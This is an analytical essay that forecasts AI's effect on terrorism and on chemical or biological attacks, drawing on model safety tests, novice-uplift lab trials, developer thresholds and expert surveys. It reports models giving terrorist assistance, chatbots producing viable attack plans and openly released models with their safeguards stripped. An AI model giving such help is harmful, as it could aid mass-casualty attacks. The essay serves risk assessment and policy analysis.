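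### From a third to three in five

The figures seemed to get much worse in October 2026, when CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported that three in five models had failed Tech Against Terrorism's safety test, which by then covered more than 130 models.

The July figure is a share of responses, while the October figure is a share of models. A model failed in October if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. A model with a 1 percent chance of giving such an answer to each request would have a 63 percent chance of failing over a hundred requests (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The two results are therefore compatible, and readers can't tell from them whether models became more or less safe between July and October.

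The October test also included models stripped of their safeguards, and all of them failed. *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that a small Meta model scored 97 with its safeguards and about 3 without them. Anyone can download and alter an openly released model, so a good score for the original does not guarantee that the copies in circulation are safe. Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 online repositories advertising models without safeguards.

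It found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. This is hard to reconcile with Boko Haram's use of several mainstream chatbots, unless the finding refers mainly to the altered models. In that case, the evidence so far is that terrorists have managed with the ordinary versions.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps people with difficult hands-on tasks comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI's leading models, which lacked the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

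From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory, four hours a day, on tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose, but they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

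The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), giving an uplift ratio of 0.79. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about equally consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

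The secondary results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3 percent without it, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7 percent against 62.5 percent) and statistically significant. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 smaller steps, and more people in the AI group than in the other group completed each of 21 steps.

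After seeing how few people finished, the researchers ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, so its result deserves less weight than the main one. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If AI gave a gain of that size at every step of a four-step attack like the one imagined earlier, the overall chance of success would rise almost fourfold. There was no such gain across the trial's three core tasks, but with nine successes in total, a real gain could easily have gone undetected.

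### What the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73 percent chance if AI tripled them.

A forecaster can use these figures to work out how far to revise an estimate. A trial like this would find no significant benefit at least 95 percent of the time if AI made no difference, and 27 percent of the time if AI tripled the odds. The likelihood ratio is 0.27 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.28, so someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of a tripling at about 22 percent. For a doubling of the odds, the same calculation gives 40 percent. The AI group did slightly worse than the other group, which is somewhat stronger evidence against a benefit than a nonsignificant result alone, but not enough to dismiss a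 doubling.

The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. A lone attacker would find the work harder than the volunteers did. An organised group might find it easier, since it could recruit a trained biologist and keep trying for years, as Aum Shinrikyo did. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay by someone who worked on the trial, argues that studies of how AI helps experts are also needed and will be much harder to run. It adds that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

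### Clumsy hands or bad advice

AI may have helped so little because the work required tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what careful technique looks like. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

Growing cells seemed to depend most on tacit knowledge, yet it was the task most people managed, with or without AI. They did worse at assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong materials. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, and that 2026 models get right some of what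 the earlier ones got wrong.

The forecast depends on why the volunteers failed. If they failed because text can't teach technique, a better chatbot would have helped them only slightly, but if it was because the chatbot was wrong, the trial's result began to go out of date with the next release. Both probably contributed, and it would take a new trial to find out how much each did.

A second study had a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems that people solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts using only the internet had also taken four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the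 novices were not getting the most out of them.

The two studies are compatible because one measured the accuracy of answers and the other measured laboratory work. A fourfold gain in accuracy would help someone held back by planning or analysis far more than someone who keeps contaminating the cells. The gain on computer tasks seems to have grown. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4 over the internet alone, and that a RAND exercise found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans written with and without AI. But the tasks differed, so better models may not explain the whole change.

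GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes new AI agents that can do some biological design work themselves, rather than only answer questions. This could help beginners and let experts test many more designs. None of the 2025 volunteers had such help. But agents still have trouble with the judgement that laboratory work requires. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five agents the records from 20 real research decisions and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two met about 41 percent of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. A beginner, unlike an expert, probably couldn't supply such a hint.

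### Developers' thresholds

AI companies use results like these to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Thresholds such as "material uplift" are so loosely worded that a company can treat its own as crossed simply because it is unsure. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company said it had definite evidence of such help.

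The laboratory trial that began the following month included Opus 4 and found no significant benefit on the core tasks. This doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to be cautious, because the company had asked whether it could exclude a serious risk, and a confidence interval that reaches 2.62 doesn't exclude one.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent trial, in which the developer, Reflection, compared its own Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone could already download. A small number of novices were each asked to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from one of the two models, and graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The novices who used Beam scored lower, and fewer of them scored any points. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection acknowledges that the exercise left out practical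 skill, troubleshooting and access to materials.

Reflection wanted to know how much releasing Beam would add to the existing risk, and Kimi K3 is a reasonable baseline for that. But the comparison doesn't measure how much either model adds to an internet search. If every developer compares its model only with the last one released, the total risk can grow without any single release seeming important. If each of ten successive models were 10 percent more helpful than the one before, the last would be about 2.6 times as helpful as the starting point. A developer can avoid this problem by also testing a group with no AI.

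### What experts and forecasters expected

Subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) predicted the results of the laboratory trial before they came out. The trial's designers had made their own assumptions when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Core tasks completed | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% | 2.1 |
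| Experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% | 2.3 |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, said the result surprised many experts. The experts clearly overestimated how many people would complete the core tasks. They expected 27 percent of the AI group, or about 21 people, to do so, and only four did. It is less clear that they were wrong about the uplift, because the ratio of 2.3 they expected lies inside the trial's confidence interval.

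According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. It makes sense for the risk to rise by less than the uplift if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles and many people who could cause an outbreak already have it. The uplift might not account for all of the doubling, since a world with such capable models would differ in other ways too.

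An earlier survey by the same institute, published in July 2025, asked experts for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do that before 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that a model already had. So experts underestimated how soon models would do well on tests, and then overestimated how many beginners would succeed with a model's help. Forecasters who use expert estimates should therefore ask separately what models can do and what people can do with them.

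These probabilities are also much harder to check than the predictions about the trial, because a decade without such an epidemic would be likely whichever figure was right. After the respondents learned the trial's result and saw each other's answers, their estimates of biological risk spanned a notably narrower range. They may have learned something, but people's estimates also tend to converge when they see each other's answers.

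### How quickly the results go out of date

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and by then several of the models they had tested were no longer the newest. GovAI says results go out of date like this because careful studies take a long time and new models come out often, and it calls for a trial every six months. It argues that the main obstacle is finding people who can run the trials, not the cost.

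Some test results stay valid longer than others. A finding of no uplift applies only to the models in the trial and the way people used them, and it may not hold for the next model. A finding of large uplift lasts longer if the model was openly released, because people can keep using it even if later models are safer. A finding that a model reliably refuses harmful requests is fragile if the model can be downloaded, because somebody may strip out its safeguards just as the results are published. A finding that refusals are weak can also become outdated, since a developer can fix a weakness in its own service within weeks.

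The baseline also changes over time. To keep the comparison group from using AI, the researchers had to block the AI summaries that search engines now display. As these summaries become part of ordinary searching, the difference between having a chatbot and not having one will shrink, even if AI as a whole is helping people more. Forecasters should therefore record which tools the comparison group had, along with the date and the models.

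### Trials, field use and the cost of waiting

Demonstrations by specialists poorly predicted how much terrorists would gain in the earlier cases, partly because specialists choose a task they expect to work and can stop after one success. To gain from a new method, terrorists have to be able to repeat the success and prefer the method to a gun or a truck. Boko Haram's regular use of AI is therefore better evidence of how much AI helps with conventional attacks than any benchmark score.

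A randomised trial is a better guide than a demonstration because it has a comparison group and can show no effect. Nobody ran such trials on drones or encrypted messaging before terrorists adopted them, so there is no record of how well a trial predicts what terrorists will do. About 94 percent of the volunteers in the laboratory trial did not finish the core tasks, even though conditions were much easier than an attacker's would be.

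The case against waiting for evidence from field use is strongest for biological weapons. The first successful release of a contagious disease could be a catastrophe, whereas a drone programme that kills a few soldiers leaves time to respond. Failed attempts may not give much warning either, since the Japanese police didn't notice Aum's early ones. If the annual risk is small, nobody could detect even a doubling of it by counting attacks, because nearly every year would pass without one either way.

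Even a small added risk of harm on that scale can justify a precaution. A trial that shows a clear uplift is therefore reason enough to act, although trials are an imperfect guide to what terrorists will do. For attacks with guns, vehicles or ordinary explosives, a government can give more weight to what terrorists actually do, because those attacks are frequent enough for a change to be noticeable and each does limited harm.

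## Writing and revising a forecast for AI: a worked example

A forecast for the next two years has to combine the evidence on AI with the longer record of drones, encryption and online instruction. That record can still help even though AI differs from all three, a common reason for rejecting such comparisons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that much of their value did not depend on close similarity. For example, it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI. A forecaster can use differences in a similar way, by asking whether each one should raise or lower the estimate.

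### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

| Feature of AI | Nearest precedent | Effect on the estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers follow-up questions | Manuals could not, and few recruits had a remote coach | Raises the expected gain | Moderate |
| Improves within months | Consumer drones and printed guns took years | Raises the gain and shortens the warning time | Moderate |
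| Costs little or nothing | Manuals and encrypted apps were also cheap | Raises use but hardly changes the gain | High |
| Supplies no materials | A shop-bought drone arrives ready to fly | Lowers the gain | High |
| The provider can read conversations | Providers cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages | Lowers the gain, mainly for lone actors | Moderate |
| Anyone can download some models | Anyone could copy a manual | Raises the gain by weakening monitoring | Low |
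| Defenders can use it too | Encryption and manuals gave the police little | Lowers the gain | Low |

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) explain in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that a chatbot can answer questions without involving anyone else, whereas each conversation with a human coach is a chance for an informer or the police to learn of the plot. They call a near-term rise in attempted attacks, and in their success rate, "a realistic possibility", which means roughly 40 to 50 percent on the British government's scale. The estimate does not cover how large the rise would be.

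The privacy they describe is also limited, because the company that runs a chatbot can read what people type, as in the Tumbler Ridge case. Monitoring should deter or expose some lone actors in countries where the police can act on a tip, but it is much less of a threat to a commander in a forest camp in Nigeria. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer avoids monitoring entirely, but so far the known plotters have mostly used popular commercial services.

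Forecasters can easily misread the speed of improvement, because terrorists don't learn as fast as models improve. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 5 percent of novices with AI completed the core tasks. After seeing the results, the people surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected only 7 percent to do so in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. These estimates could be too low, because AI has often done better on benchmarks than forecasters expected.

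The history of bomb manuals suggests that the need for materials is the clearest reason for caution about forecasting large gains. Kempkey and colleagues report that AI agents can now run some laboratory equipment, which may make it easier to turn a plan into a weapon, but these agents are least developed at the final stage, getting the weapon to its target.

The benefit to defenders is the hardest to judge, because nobody has measured whether AI helps them more than it helps terrorists. The CSIS brief predicts that AI will strengthen both terrorists' planning and counter-terrorism tools, with greater surveillance risks as a result.

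The record of earlier technologies is therefore a good guide to terrorists' use of AI, since AI is at least as cheap and available as the technologies they adopted before. It is a less reliable guide to harm, because some differences between AI and those technologies suggest more harm and others less, and the sizes of most are unknown. The three forecasts below therefore treat use, organisation and mass casualties separately.

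### Plots in Europe and North America

> There is a 67 percent chance that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, police, prosecutors, courts or AI companies will publicly link generative AI to the preparation of at least 20 more terrorist or extremist plots in Europe and North America.

A plot counts in the year its AI use becomes public, so nobody has to wait for a trial. The count should follow ICCT's rules. ICCT counted 11 plots between the start of 2025 and late October 2026, or about one every two months. At that rate, there would be 12 over the two years of the forecast.

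The rate will probably rise, and the table below gives three possibilities. The chance of at least 20 plots in each case comes from the Poisson model, but the weights are judgements.

| Rate of documented plots | Expected in two years | Chance of at least 20 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 | 2% | 25% |
| Doubled | 24 | 82% | 45% |
| Tripled | 36 | Over 99% | 30% |

(0.25 × 0.02) + (0.45 × 0.82) + (0.30 × 1.00) = 67 percent

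With a threshold of 12 plots instead of 20, the same method gives 88 percent.

Most of the probability is on a rise because investigators now know to look for chatbots, and because the spread of chatbots through everyday life will raise the count even if AI helps nobody. AI may also add to the number of plots without helping anyone carry them out. ICCT cites research suggesting that job losses and social isolation could create new grievances, and that AI executives and data centres could become targets.

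The total number of attacks need not rise. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025, down from the 58 that Europol counted in 2024. About half of the 45 failed or were foiled, and six people died. Even if all 20 plots in the forecast took place in the EU, and the EU continued to have 45 attacks a year, AI would feature in only 22 percent of them, which is probably below the share of young Europeans who already use chatbots.

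The EU's overall figure of about half is a rough baseline for comparing plotters with and without AI, though it has the bias towards completed attacks described earlier.

The result could also depend on who counts as an extremist. Cook describes official concern about young people who meet online and commit "violence for the sake of violence", with no clear political aim. These people are likely to use chatbots, so including them could push the count past 20 much sooner. Whoever keeps the count should decide before 2027 begins whether to include them.

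### A second group with an AI unit

> There is a 50 percent probability that, by 31 December 2028, public evidence will show that an organised terrorist group other than Boko Haram's two factions has had a unit dedicated to using AI for its operations.

ADF Magazine quotes Juelich describing Boko Haram's use of AI as "institutionalized through specialized units and internal training". To make this testable, a forecaster should define a unit as at least two people whose assigned work includes using AI to answer other members' questions about operations. A media team that makes videos would not count, nor would a commander with a private subscription. The evidence should come from at least two independent sources, such as interviews and captured documents.

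There has been one such disclosure in the four years since ChatGPT's release. A common correction for small counts adds half an event:

(1 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.375 disclosures a year

Over two years, the chance of at least one more is 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53 percent.

A different method gives nearly the same answer. The same foreign trainers may have visited other groups, and ICCT takes Juelich's research as evidence that jihadist organisations give their regional affiliates AI training and guidelines. So it seems about 90 percent likely that another such unit exists or will exist by the deadline. If there is a 55 percent chance that it becomes public in time, the forecast is 0.90 × 0.55, or about 50 percent. The 55 percent is little more than a guess, though researchers and intelligence agencies now have a good reason to ask other former fighters the questions Juelich asked.

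If no evidence of another unit has become public by the end of 2028, the forecast will have failed, but the probability that another unit exists should fall only from 90 to about 80 percent, because such evidence is so hard to get.

### An attack that kills a hundred people

> There is a 3 percent probability that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, a non-state actor somewhere in the world will carry out a chemical or biological attack that kills at least 100 people.

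The attack counts whether or not the attacker used AI, because investigators might never find out. The chemical or biological agent must cause the deaths, so deaths from the blast of a truck bomb that also carries chlorine would not count. A mass poisoning within a group would not count either. An example is Jonestown, Guyana, where more than 900 members of an American religious movement died in 1978, most of them from cyanide. If investigators cannot agree by the end of 2030 whether a state was responsible, the forecast should be marked "unresolved".

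The base rate here assumes that a check of the Global Terrorism Database would find no attack meeting the definition in the 57 years from 1970 to 2026. The database lacks most records for 1993, but an attack that large would have been widely reported. Adding half an event, as before, gives:

(0 + 0.5) ÷ 57 = 0.88 percent a year, or about 1.7 percent over two years

AI could multiply this rate:

| Multiplier for AI | Probability over two years |
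|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 1.7% |
| 2 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 8.4% |
| 10 | 16% |

The starting figure of 1.7 percent already depends partly on judgement. Starting the count after Aum's attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 would leave 31 years instead of 57 and raise the figure to 3.2 percent. Using Laplace's rule instead of adding half an event would also roughly double the original figure. Each of these choices changes the forecast about as much as assuming that AI doubles the risk.

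*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper objection to any estimate of this kind, the "Lucretius problem" of inferring future risks only from past experience. AI might make an unprecedented attack possible, in which case 57 quiet years would be poor evidence. Carpenter and colleagues propose that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios before attaching numbers to them. This could reveal dangers that a base rate leaves out, though it can't establish how likely they are. The multiplier in the forecast above has to account for those dangers.

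Most of the evidence on the size of the multiplier comes from expert judgement. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled attacks in which one person, or a very small group, starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. He estimated that the annual probability would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, almost sevenfold, if a trial showed that AI enabled an additional 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel found that AI helped people write satisfactory attack plans. The number of people able to carry out such an attack would rise elevenfold, but the probability would rise less because he assumed that the newly capable people would be less likely to try than trained biologists. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, gave medians of 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

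*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the earlier of the two expert surveys described above, implies a multiplier of 5 if AI reaches several capabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, a fivefold gain in laboratory skill alone raises the median risk from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, a multiplier of little more than 2.

All of these estimates concern epidemics, and some include accidents. A chemical attack would not need to start an epidemic, but it would have to kill about eight times as many people as Aum did in Tokyo. AI's effect on chemical attacks could be quite different, and none of the surveys measured it.

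A multiplier of 2 is a reasonable central estimate, and gives roughly 3 percent. It does not take a dramatic breakthrough. Kempkey and colleagues break the expected harm into the number of attempts, their success rate and their severity. If AI led to 25 percent more attempts, a 40 percent higher success rate and a 15 percent higher chance that a successful attack would kill 100 people, the combined effect would be

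1.25 × 1.40 × 1.15 = about 2.0

These three figures are invented, but each is modest. A tenfold rise would require all three to more than double.

The plausible range is 1 to 8 percent. The lower end is below the base rate because the base rate calculation includes half an event that never happened, and because the Islamic State has lost the territory where it ran its chemical weapons programme. The upper end assumes a fivefold effect, which would be possible if AI passed tests like Righetti's early in 2027 and an attacker quickly took advantage.

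A tenfold effect by the end of 2028 looks too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16 percent chance of an AI disaster of any kind by 2031, and respondents considered infrastructure failures and cyberattacks more likely causes than deliberate human use of AI as a weapon. A tenfold effect would give the same 16 percent chance to chemical and biological attacks alone, two years sooner.

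### Four ways to get the wrong number

A news search for "AI" and "terrorism" returns thousands of articles about a few dozen cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents that draws on press reports. One entry, *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), is partly AI-generated. A forecaster who counted this entry, the news reports behind it and the studies behind those reports would count the same cases several times. The forecaster should count plots or groups instead, with one line for each.

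The same entry also treats use as uplift. It calls AI's role "pivotal" merely because chatbots provided information that facilitated attacks.

Another mistake is to combine deaths in war zones with deaths in Western cities. Kempkey and colleagues cite Global Terrorism Index figures showing that about 98 percent of deaths from terrorism occur in countries in conflict. If AI made attacks in those countries 10 percent deadlier and had no effect elsewhere, total deaths would rise by 9.8 percent, and someone in Paris might wrongly think their risk had risen by a tenth. If deaths doubled in peaceful countries and stayed the same in war zones, the total would rise by only 2 percent, and anyone looking only at the worldwide figure would miss a disaster in Europe.

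The fourth mistake is to count signs that share a cause as separate evidence. Suppose a forecaster doubles the mass-casualty rate because models score better on biology tests, again because a survey of experts is more pessimistic, and a third time because novices do better in a new trial. The estimate rises from 1.7 to 13 percent. But better models probably explain all three observations, and the experts may have read the test results. Doubling the rate only once gives 3.4 percent. Kempkey and colleagues face the same problem because the spread of AI contributes to several of the dangers they assess, and they warn readers about double-counting.

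### When to change the forecasts

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on when AI might match people at most work, recommends choosing in advance the observations that would prompt a reassessment. Otherwise a forecaster can explain away any inconvenient evidence. The table below lists these observations for the three forecasts.

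| Observation | Forecast | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 plots documented in 2027 | 20 plots | 67% | 90% |
| 6 plots documented in 2027 | 20 plots | 67% | 8% |
| One credible report of another AI unit, not yet confirmed | Second AI unit | 50% | 75% |
| No such report by the end of 2027 | Second AI unit | 50% | 30% |
| A group with an AI unit is found working on chemical or biological weapons | 100 deaths | 3% | 10% |
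| A laboratory trial finds a fivefold uplift | 100 deaths | 3% | 7% |
| A trial of current models finds no uplift | 100 deaths | 3% | 2% |
| No attack by the end of 2027 | 100 deaths | 3% | 1.5% |

The new estimates for plots follow from the three rates considered earlier. Six plots in 2027 would suggest that the rate had not risen, and 14 more would have to come to light in 2028 to reach 20. Twelve would suggest that it had doubled, and only eight more would be needed.

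After a quiet 2027, some of the estimates fall, mainly because less time remains. The forecast in *World at Risk* was repeated without this adjustment.

The changes after a laboratory trial are based on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Sixty-five respondents answered again after learning the result of the 2025 trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A change of that size seems about right for one small trial of older models. A larger trial of current models, including agents, would justify a bigger change.

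The increases to 75 and 10 percent are judgements. Intent matters for the second, but the 3 percent estimate already accounts for the past interest in mass-casualty weapons that some former Boko Haram members described, according to The Decoder. Evidence that a group had assigned people and materials to pursuing such weapons would be new.

The same applies to many alarming stories. Juelich reports that all four chatbots in the GAO's November 2026 test produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. Another test with the same result in 2027 would add almost nothing, since the forecasts already assume that chatbots can do this. A test in which chatbots no longer produced viable plans would be more informative, if downloadable models had also become less helpful.

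Forecasters can also look for signs by imagining that an attack has happened and working out what led to it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, co-written by Juelich, uses this method to identify mistakes by developers, distributors and governments. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that AI makes possible. Such predictions are useful even to people who disagree with them, because everyone can later check the same list.

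How often to revise a forecast depends on how quickly the evidence changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* publishes weekly estimates of catastrophic risks, made by a group of AI models that search for news and give reasons for their probabilities. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. A weekly check would help catch an observation from the table, but in most weeks the three forecasts above should hardly move. If they rise and fall with the headlines, the forecaster is probably reacting to how much attention the subject is getting rather than to evidence.

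### What to do about 3 percent

A low probability can support a definite decision. After a technician at a Siberian laboratory died of plague in 2026, the forecasting team Sentinel estimated a 0.7 percent chance (range 0.1 to 2.0 percent) of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next 12 months. *Top Forecasters On The Plague* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the team's advice that the incident deserved monitoring "but not alarm", which most readers can use more easily than the number alone.

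For larger decisions, a government also has to know how much a precaution would change the probability. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't answer this question. Suppose AI raises the two-year risk of a mass-casualty attack from 1.7 to 3.4 percent, and a precaution would remove a quarter of the increase. If such an attack killed 500 people on average, the precaution would save

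0.017 × 0.25 × 500 = about 2 lives

In Righetti's figures, 12,000 deaths equal a loss of about $100 billion, or $8.3 million per death. At that rate, the precaution is worth about $18 million over two years.

Now suppose that one such attack in a hundred started an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, Righetti's central estimate of the deaths if an epidemic took hold. The average death toll would rise from 500 to about 25,500, and the same precaution would be worth about $900 million, even though the probability of an attack had not changed. Nearly all of the extra value comes from a rare outcome that the forecast of 100 deaths does not distinguish from a much smaller attack.

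Some defences take years to build, so there is a case for acting early. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for building several layers of defence before AI-enabled biological weapons become undeniably advanced or prove effective.

The opposing argument is that money and skilled people used to guard against a rare attack can't be used elsewhere. A precaution therefore has to do more good than the best alternative use of the same money, not just more than doing nothing. If spending $18 million on protecting villages in north-eastern Nigeria would save ten lives, spending it to save two from a hypothetical chemical attack is a poor use of it. The $900 million figure doesn't settle the matter, because it relies on an invented probability of one in a hundred. Anyone defending a budget could choose a probability that gave the answer they wanted.

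In a related argument, Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to hire people who understand conventional attacks and to treat these attacks as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. It adds that a major AI-enabled attack could bring hasty, heavy-handed regulation that would set back American AI development. If so, even a conventional attack could do harm far beyond its direct damage, which is another reason not to devote all resources to the rarest threat.

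The two positions are furthest apart on measures that would help only against an engineered epidemic. Better disease surveillance also detects natural outbreaks, so it can be worth buying even if the 3 percent forecast is much too high. A costly restriction on useful AI models has no such added benefit. A government could reasonably pay for the surveillance now and prepare the restriction, but introduce it only if a trial found a large uplift or investigators found a capable group working on such a weapon. By waiting, it would accept the risk that the first clear evidence is an attack.
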